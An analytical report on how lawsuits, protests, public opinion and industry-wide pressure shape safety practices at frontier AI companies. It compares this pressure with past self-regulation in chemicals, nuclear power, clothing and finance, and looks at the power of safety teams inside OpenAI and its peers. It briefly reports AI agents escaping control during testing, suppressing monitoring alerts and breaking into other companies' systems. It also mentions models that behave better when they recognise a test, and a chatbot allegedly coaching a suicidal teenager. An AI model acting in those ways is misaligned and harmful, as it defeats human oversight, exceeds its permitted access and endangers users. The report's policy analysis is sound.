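Child safety is the clearest case. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. The next month California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by the company's response (Insurance Journal, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and 42 states jointly subpoenaed the company days after it filed to go public (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). In August OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for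 teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations.

That was a change in conduct, but its value is disputed. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the watchdog group Common Sense Media found some of the new protections did not work as intended. Other companies have also acted on child safety. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI, facing a wrongful-death suit of its own, had built a separate service for users under 18.

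Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT harms teenagers and that the company misleads people about its safety testing. AI products change quickly, so court cases tend to lag behind them. OpenAI withdrew the version of ChatGPT behind many of the incidents in Florida's suit four months before Florida filed it, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*.

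Bonta's own suit, filed on 16 November, deals more directly with the dangers that safety standards are meant to address. He alleges that OpenAI tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. According to his complaint, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, only 27 of which it had made public. If so, the investigation uncovered about three times as many incidents as the company had volunteered.

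The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Xinhua reports that Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court treats each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would pay about $400,000, which is trivial for a company seeking a trillion-dollar listing. If it counts each user whom OpenAI misled, the penalty for a million users would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works, which could matter more than either sum, though the order would bind only OpenAI. The company had announced better-isolated test environments and more monitoring in August, before Bonta opened his investigation, so his suit didn't cause those changes.

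The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began investigating AI companies in the summer and sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). In subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, the agency asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The change so far is disclosure to the government, and the public may not see what the companies disclose.

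### Protests

Protesters can do little to cost a company money, so they mostly try to embarrass it. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. It published a short one about three weeks later and fuller test results at the end of April. In June, PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI's open letter, which accused Google of breaking a promise it made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

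When Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published its safety documents at about the same time, so its disclosure had improved on the exact point in dispute. PauseAI can claim some of the credit, but Google would probably have had to publish more anyway, because new EU duties had begun to apply in August and California had passed SB 53 in September.

Hunger strikers asked for much more. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. No company stopped its work. Trazzi, however, wanted Demis Hassabis only to say publicly that Google DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other companies did too. Four months later, Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined.

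Nothing shows that the hunger strike caused that answer. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, provided that well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time under terms that all could verify. None of the companies offered to go first or said what would trigger or end a pause. Several endorsed this option in the same period that they were weakening their promises to pause alone. Their statements fit an assurance game, in which each company would pause if it were confident the others would too, but a company with no intention of pausing could easily make the same statements.

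### Is public opinion strong enough to matter?

Most Americans favour more control over AI. In a September 2026 AP-NORC Center survey of US adults, drawn from a randomly recruited panel, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

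Other pollsters asked about regulation directly. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but a University of Southern California survey also found a majority for more regulation (Millman, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026). A Harvard and Harris poll found 74% of voters in favour of regulation by a bipartisan government agency (MediaPost, *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation*, 2026), though the word "bipartisan" probably raised that figure.

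People can tell a pollster they want more regulation without giving anything up. Navigator found that AI still ranks below inflation and the economy among the issues people want politicians to tackle. It also found that even AI's heaviest users want more regulation, but they are evidently still using it, so a company that looked only at its sales would see no reason to change.

Public opinion seems to reach AI companies through politics. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million, some of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, the fund reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026, while funds that favour AI safety had become a major force in the midterm elections. Donors may have stopped giving for reasons unrelated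 to public opinion. But elected attorneys general have sued OpenAI in the same political climate, and most of them will want votes again. Public opinion is strong enough to make officials act against AI companies, though nobody has shown that it changes a company's decision about releasing a model on its own.

### When pressure spreads to the whole industry

In most of the cases above, pressure changed what one company did. Pressure spreads more easily when the public can't tell the companies apart. People who read about a rogue agent may remember that "AI" did it and forget whose AI it was, which creates the shared downside that Askell and colleagues list. Companies under attack encourage this confusion by spreading the blame. When California sued OpenAI, the company's spokesman made the fair point that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified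 (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Companies can also become more open about incidents when their competitors do. In August 2026 Meta announced that one of its models had broken into another company's systems, after OpenAI and Anthropic had described incidents of their own, according to an Associated Press report carried by SHOOTonline. Once two companies have admitted to something, a third risks less by admitting it too, and it would suffer more if a reporter found out first.

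Government rules spread pressure more reliably because they can bind companies that have done nothing to attract attention. In October 2026, the Trump administration accused Anthropic of "fraudulent" use of government systems. Curi reported that the president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by announcing that every AI company must report incidents immediately and fix them. Five companies also expanded their safety frameworks before their legal deadlines, which fits the same pattern. Even xAI, which ignored the survey, published a fuller framework.

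One company's concession can also become the standard by which others are judged. In August 2026, Meta agreed to add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram in an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. The terms bound only Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, according to Fortune. OpenAI has now made a similar appeal, telling the states that it wanted policies for the entire industry and "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

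Self-interest is enough to explain these appeals. Before the settlement, a strict common rule would have cost Meta money. Afterwards, Meta had to pay that cost anyway, and a common rule would remove its rivals' advantage. A company that has just lost a fight is therefore a useful ally for people who want standards. Its rivals don't have the same reason to agree, so its appeal is likely to have no effect until legislators or plaintiffs in another lawsuit take it up.

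### Does pressure backfire?

One complaint about pressure is that it falls hardest on the companies that respond to it. Baron and Diermeier's model predicts this, since campaigners look for targets that will give way. Anthropic earned the best grade in the AI Safety Index, yet it was the only company the FTC named when it demanded testimony from executives in October. Anthropic had already warned investors to expect disproportionate scrutiny from the government. The FTC has not named xAI, which got an F. Impressing Bonta in 2025 may also have gained OpenAI little, since he sued it the following year.

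The evidence for this complaint is weaker than it looks. Anthropic and OpenAI build some of the most powerful models and have reported serious incidents, so investigators have good reasons to start with them. The FTC told Curi that people at other AI companies had also received demands and that more organisations would receive them. Anthropic had also quarrelled with the administration over military use, which is unrelated to being too responsive on safety. Bonta was pleased about progress on child safety and sued over runaway agents, which are a separate issue. An attorney general should not grant immunity on one issue in return for progress on another.

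Pressure may also reward vague promises, because a promise to take safety seriously is harder to visibly break than a pledge to pause at a stated level of danger. The four companies that weakened their pause pledges made it harder for outsiders to show that they had broken them. Critics can counter this by marking companies down for vagueness, as the Index's reviewers do when a framework has no measurable thresholds. This works only on companies that care about the grade, so a law that spells out what a framework must contain is a stronger remedy.

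The most serious worry is that outside pressure discourages companies from disclosing safety problems. Bonta's complaint drew on OpenAI's own publications. The company had reported in October that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at every AI company have probably noticed that the complaint used these publications. A company that expects its safety research to be used in a lawsuit may decide not to publish it, or not to do it.

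So far the companies have continued to publish their findings. OpenAI published the research on supervision about three weeks after eight states sued it. In their complaint, the states also criticize OpenAI for the incidents it left out, so withholding information is risky too when investigators can demand documents. Companies have more reason to withhold findings that no investigator would think to request. A duty to report incidents reduces the pressure to withhold them because it applies to every company, so an honest company no longer stands out for reporting the most.

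Pressure could also turn AI safety into a partisan cause, which would make laws harder to pass and easier to repeal. The issue has support from both parties so far. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October were Republicans, and Bonta is a Democrat. In Navigator's poll, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation, and majorities on both sides are unusual in American politics. The 44 attorneys general who warned twelve AI companies about harm to children, in a letter described in the Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states*, also came from both parties. The issue has not polarised yet, but it still could, particularly if one party becomes closely identified with it.

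### Moderate and radical campaigners

Campaigners disagree about how much to ask for and how to ask for it.

| | Moderate campaigners | Radical campaigners |
|---|---|---|
| Typical demand | A prompt safety report, an outside audit, protection for whistleblowers | A halt to frontier AI development |
| Main methods | Rankings, expert advice, draft laws | Street protests, blockades, hunger strikes |
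| What they need | Information from the companies | Attention from the public |
| Most likely gain | Disclosure | Wider discussion of ideas that once sounded extreme |
| Main risk | Companies do the minimum and claim credit for it | The public turns against the campaigners |

By Baron and Diermeier's reasoning, a company will nearly always refuse to halt, because it could lose its lead by stopping alone, and no hunger strike can threaten a loss that large. A company gives up very little by publishing a report on time, which favours the moderates. But the moderates depend on the companies for information and may soften their criticism to keep receiving it.

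Radical activists may unintentionally help moderates in their movement. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) found, in experiments on animal rights and climate campaigns, that when one group used radical tactics, people became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement, which looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect. However, *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found that extreme protests, such as blocking a highway, made people less supportive of the movement behind them. Neither paper studied AI, which most people know less about than they do about the climate.

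The two camps also overlap. The Future of Life Institute grades companies, as a moderate group would, but one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. PauseAI wants development to stop, but its letter about Gemini asked Google to keep a promise about publishing safety information. Google's later disclosure concerned PauseAI's most modest demand and is the closest the group has come to a visible success.

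## What happened when other industries set safety standards under pressure?

The pressure on AI companies is too recent to show whether it produces lasting standards. Chemical makers, nuclear utilities, clothing brands and stockbrokers have longer records. All four agreed on common rules after a disaster or a scandal, but some rules had far more effect than others.

### Chemicals: a promise with no penalty

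In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The whole industry's reputation suffered. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. Insurers became reluctant to cover anything involving chemicals.

In 1989 the chemical industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify the results companies had to achieve. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) pointed out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. One board member of the association called Responsible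 Care's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result.

King and Lenox could test the programme because American law had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987. They used reports from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, for the years up to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. Finally, they compared how the scores of members and non-members changed.

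Members started out dirtier than similar companies and then improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was small, about a tenth of the usual spread in yearly changes, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies. That stricter test relies on little data, though, because it can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period. The safer conclusion is that members did no better than non-members.

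The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in these years, but that drop doesn't show that Responsible Care worked. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were. But in a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed plants until 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

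Responsible Care did help chemical companies' share prices. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) examined 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 and the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations. It left out Bhopal because that accident was so extreme. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one company lowered the share prices of others in the same line of business by about 0.3% over the next five days. After Bhopal the loss grew to 1.1%, and after the launch of Responsible Care it became negligible. Fading memories of Bhopal don't seem to explain the recovery, since time since the disaster had no significant effect of its own.

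Barnett and King credit better communication, such as plant tours and quick explanations after an accident. The losses shrank when the company that had the accident was a member, and free-riding non-members' shares benefited as much as members' did. Together with the pollution studies, this suggests that a common standard can relieve the pressure that produced it before companies change much.

The record on accidents is better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method also found a reduction, but a much smaller one of 0.66 per 100 plants. Self-interest may explain the difference from pollution, since an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from toxic emissions falls on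 other people.

The programme's effect within each company depended on which staff took part. *Industry Codes of Practice* (Nash, 2002) describes a study of 16 mid-sized firms. In some, staff mostly documented what they were already doing. In others, product managers and designers joined the environmental specialists, and at the most committed firms senior managers oversaw the work and funded it properly. The code could therefore give safety staff a reason to demand resources, but in some firms it mostly gave them paperwork.

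The association later became stricter. It began giving a board committee the names of lagging companies, and from 2005 it made outside certification compulsory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the 2005 change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. The reason may be what the inspections covered. According to Nash, inspectors in the earlier voluntary checks confirmed that a company had a plan for transport accidents but didn't evaluate whether the plan worked.

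Chemical distributors adopted a tougher code. Their association required outside inspections and expelled three companies in 1995 and nine more after 1998 for refusing them. Nash traces this to the distributors' suppliers, the chemical manufacturers. Responsible Care required manufacturers to audit their distributors, and a distributor that failed could lose its business. Although the manufacturers would not police one another, they were willing to check companies that depended on them. All 16 firms in the earlier study had started auditing the carriers that moved their chemicals.

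### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals who were not rivals

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Nobody died, but the accident frightened the public. A presidential commission told the utilities to set and police their own standards of excellence. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year, and every American utility with a reactor joined. One industry leader, Lee, said the accident had taught utilities that "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us", according to the industry newsletter NEI Insight (1999). He said they had also learned that a plant could comply with the regulations and still be unsafe.

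INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers and operators on loan from other utilities, who watch the crews at work and compare what they see with INPO's criteria. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. The engineers and operators on loan take the methods they see back to their own plants.

Utility chief executives see INPO's grades, but the public doesn't. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's standard account of INPO, describes meetings at which the head of a badly run utility had to face his peers. A poor grade also costs money, because the utilities' jointly owned insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

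Embarrassment did not always work. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) spent years privately warning the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little result. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism of the company's management to the board, and the two top executives left. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox note that INPO has twice shown the regulator an assessment of a plant.

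American reactors became more reliable. In the early 1980s a typical reactor shut down automatically several times a year because of a fault, and by the late 1990s the average was below one. It is impossible to say how much of this INPO achieved, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the industry's trade group NEI, credits the utilities' safety culture and a strong regulator as well as INPO. But inspectors from both INPO and the regulator missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

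### Clothing: a contract that unions could enforce

Rana Plaza, a building full of clothing factories near Dhaka, collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. An engineer had called the building unsafe the day before, after cracks appeared, but had no power to act on the danger, and factory managers ordered their workers back inside. Auditors had visited some of the factories on behalf of Western brands, but their job was to check working conditions, and they never looked for structural problems.

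Unions and labour groups were already asking brands to sign a binding safety agreement before the Rana Plaza collapse. In 2012 the owner of Tommy Hilfiger accepted one that would take effect only when four companies had signed. This condition suits an assurance game because no signatory risks being careful alone. Only one other company, the German retailer Tchibo, signed before the collapse. Within weeks of it, dozens of brands had joined a new version, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, and the total later passed 200.

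The Accord was a contract between brands and unions. Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published their findings. Brands had to help make repairs affordable and had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. If a brand broke its obligations, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the award. The unions brought cases against two brands in 2016, and both settled, one for $2.3 million.

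Walmart, Gap and other North American companies declined to sign and formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which covered about 700 factories. The Alliance also inspected buildings and cut off factories that would not make repairs, but unions were not parties to it and could not take a brand to arbitration.

By the end of 2018, both groups reported that factories had completed about 90% of the required repairs. On that measure, the Alliance's weaker agreement did as well as the Accord's stronger one, which counts against the idea that only binding promises work. But the comparison is imperfect because many factories supplied members of both groups, and the Alliance had to show critics that it was no worse than the Accord. The groups differed more clearly in how long they lasted. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, while brands and unions renewed the Accord and later extended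 it to Pakistan.

### Finance: self-regulation backed by law

American stockbrokers have regulated themselves under government supervision since the 1930s. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after the crash of 1929 and hearings that exposed widespread abuses. In 1938, Congress allowed associations of brokers to police their own members under SEC oversight. The present association, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), was formed by a merger in 2007. Three AI companies are planning a standards body modeled on it.

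FINRA is a private organisation, but its power comes from the law. A firm that wants to trade securities for the American public must generally register with the SEC and join FINRA, so expulsion puts it out of business. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them.

FINRA's examiners inspect firms and bring charges, and a panel hears the case. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2021 the trading app Robinhood agreed to pay about $70 million, FINRA's largest penalty, over misleading information and service failures. FINRA's rules also strengthen compliance staff, whose work is the equivalent of safety work. Every firm must name a chief compliance officer, and its chief executive must certify each year that the firm has procedures for following the rules.

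An industry regulator with legal authority can still come under the influence of the firms it oversees. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed in public price data that dealers on the Nasdaq market avoided certain prices, which kept their profit on each trade high. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the dealers had too much influence over their regulator, FINRA's predecessor, and that it had failed to police them. The regulator had to separate regulation from running the market and spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. Like King and Lenox in the chemical industry, Christie and Schultz were outsiders who used good data to find what the industry's own inspectors had missed.

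### Which features went with success?

| Scheme | Can a company stay out? | Who checks? | Worst likely penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Yes | The company itself | A call from the association |
| INPO | Only by giving up its insurance | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | Higher premiums and a report to the regulator |
| Bangladesh Accord | Yes, but campaigners will notice | Independent engineers | Arbitration for a brand, loss of customers for a factory |
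| FINRA | No, if it serves the public | FINRA's examiners | Expulsion from the business |

The scheme with the weakest penalties has the worst record. Andrew King, who worked on both of the earlier studies, drew a similar lesson in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He puts a direct penalty for non-compliance first among the conditions for success, followed by impartial checks and a way to revise the rules. He also thought the reforms to Responsible Care were working, but the later studies of certification offer little support for this and suggest that outside inspectors achieve little by checking paperwork.

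Groups other than the state can impose the penalty. Insurers, unions and large customers all did so in these cases, and the chemical distributors expelled members because their suppliers cared about the result. Who imposes the penalty matters less than whether it is too serious for a company to ignore. But four cases can't show which feature matters most, because the stronger schemes had several at once.

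### How well do these cases fit AI?

The small number of frontier AI companies is an advantage. Six signed the White House accord, far fewer than in any of these schemes, so each can watch the others closely. They also share a reputation, as the nuclear utilities did. Trout proposes an arrangement close to the nuclear industry's, in which a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the AI developers, would cover catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He doubts that the companies would create such an insurer unless a law required it.

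But nuclear utilities had much less reason than AI companies to keep secrets from one another. Most were local monopolies in 1979, so a utility in Ohio lost no customers by teaching one in Georgia how to run a reactor. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks watching Anthropic's staff at work would learn things worth a great deal of money. AI companies could use independent inspectors instead, as the Accord did, but they would have to find people who understand the newest models and don't work for a competitor.

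AI also changes much faster. A reactor runs for decades, so an inspection every two years covers nearly the same machine as the last one. A frontier AI company may release several models in those two years. The chemical industry took about 15 years to go from self-assessment to compulsory certification, and an AI standard that improved at that pace would describe models no longer in use.

Measures of safety are also harder to agree on in AI. An engineer can check whether a fire door opens, and King and Lenox could count pounds of arsenic. There is no equivalent count for the danger of an AI model, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Askell and colleagues noted that customers can't judge the safety of a complex AI system for themselves, just as passengers can't judge aviation software. When outsiders can't tell good companies from bad ones, a common standard can serve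 as what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen", which makes all the signatories look alike. AI has no public record comparable to the toxic emissions reports, and a study like King and Lenox's would be almost impossible without one.

Foreign competition is the other large difference. Americans can't import electricity from nuclear plants across the Pacific, and a foreign broker that wants American customers has to follow American rules. But Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the White House accord, and anyone can download and run the models they publish. The Bangladesh Accord reached foreign factories only because the brands were their customers, and American AI companies have no such leverage over their Chinese rivals.

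The sample may also be unrepresentative. Nash found only about seven codes of environmental practice among the thousands of national trade associations in the United States. Researchers study the schemes that exist and write most about the striking ones, so the literature mostly omits industries that had a disaster, talked about standards and then did nothing.

Companies may also feel little pressure when their products do great harm. Nash contrasts chemical makers with drug companies, which had no plans for such a code even though a 1998 study had estimated that side effects killed more than 100,000 Americans a year. She suggests that people forgive drug companies because they feel the benefits themselves, whereas most chemicals reach them only inside other products. People who use a popular chatbot also feel its benefits themselves, so the company behind it looks more like a drug company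 than like Union Carbide.

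## How much power do safety teams have inside AI companies?

The chemical industry's code of practice gave safety staff at some firms a reason to demand resources, but at others it gave them mostly paperwork. A common AI standard could have either effect, depending on how much power the safety team has. A safety team has power if it can change what the company does when its leaders would rather do something else. If testers recommend a six-week cyberattack test that the chief executive already wanted, outsiders learn nothing about the testers' power when the company runs it.

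Outsiders seldom see the disagreements, but they can look at six things that affect who wins them.

| Measure | What to ask about the cyberattack test |
|---|---|
| Reporting line | Does the head of testing answer to the person who has to get the model finished? |
| Say over releases | If the testers want two more weeks, who can refuse? |
| Resources | Do they have the staff and computing power to test the model properly? |
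| Access to the board | Can they take a disagreement to the directors without the chief executive's permission? |
| Freedom to publish | Can they publish a bad result? |
| Protection from dismissal | Can the company fire a tester who keeps objecting? |

A high score on one measure doesn't make up for a low score on another. The right to block a release helps a safety team little if it lacks the computing power to run the test that would justify blocking, and testers who fear for their jobs may never use that right.

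### Who decides on a release?

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff first run automated tests on a model and write up the results. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees, then judges whether the model has reached one of two danger levels. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a "Critical" model could create a new kind of threat. Staff then write a second report on the planned safeguards, and the group recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it.

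OpenAI's advisory group has little formal power. Company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can decide without it, because the group cannot "filibuster". But OpenAI has to document the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its advice, so a chief executive can't easily ignore it in secret.

| Company and date of framework | Who makes the final decision | What safety staff do | Role of the board or trustees |
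|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Chief executive or a delegate | Recommend | A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Draft and criticise the risk report | The board approves policy changes, and trustees receive risk reports |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | Assess the model and its safeguards | Not public |
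| Meta, 2025 | Unnamed senior decision-makers | Assess the risk | Not public |
| xAI, 2025 | Not public | Take charge of particular risks | Not public |

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published fuller frameworks since the versions in the table and may now divide the work differently. None of the five documents gives the number of safety staff, their share of the company's computing power or how often leaders have overruled them.

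Anthropic's arrangement looks the strongest, since a safety officer shares the decision with the chief executive. If both have to agree, the officer has a veto, which nobody below the board has at OpenAI. Anthropic's first two safety officers were co-founders, who are hard to push aside but also have a large personal stake in the company's success.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

OpenAI has the longest and best-documented record. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2% of the new total. Even so, about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that it had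 never received anywhere near the promised amount, and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

By then the team no longer existed. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into its other research groups. Leike said he had been disagreeing with the leadership about the company's core priorities and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Less than ten days after dissolving the team, OpenAI announced a safety committee of its board (Fortune, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on the committee until September, although it would review his decisions.

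Other safety staff left more quietly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained. He thought those who left were "individually giving up". In October OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage had helped write the 2019 papers on cooperation between AI companies.

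OpenAI formed its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it 16 months later. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI transferred the team's seven members to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". The team's job was to promote the company's mission, so OpenAI probably lost less safety research by closing it than by closing its Superalignment team.

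OpenAI made a bigger change in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had merged safety into research. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed three more departures by mid-August: Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams.

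The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. As The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out, nobody disputes that specialists in separate teams now do the work; the disagreement is over whether to call that a Preparedness team. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, now studies the implications of self-improving AI.

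There is a good case for mixing safety staff with researchers, which Holmes made in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* after the 2024 reorganisation and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made again in 2026. A separate safety team may see a model only shortly before launch, when changes are hardest to make. Staff who work alongside the researchers can find a problem during training, when it is easier to fix. But the executive who hears their objections also has to get the model finished. Safety staff at OpenAI have probably gained information and lost independence by being merged with the researchers, so their access to the board matters more than before.

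Safety staff may also feel less secure in their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, reportedly for mishandling sensitive information (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR, an independent testing organisation, when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. In a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*), Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of a press leak and said they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. They warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, because behaviour that was normal one month seemed to be grounds for dismissal the next.

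In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed plans for erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. It is hard to judge from outside why she was fired, but staff who can't tell whether it was for her dissent have a reason to be careful about objecting themselves.

### Cases in which safety work delayed a model

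OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the best evidence that safety work can still delay a launch. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Its framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

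Other training slowed too. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. (The figure has nothing to do with the 20% promised to Superalignment.)

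On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical but judged its safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model refused 91.5% of prohibited cyberattack requests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. At first, only a small group of testers would get access to its most advanced hacking abilities. So internal tests changed the launch date, the safeguards and who could use the model's most advanced abilities.

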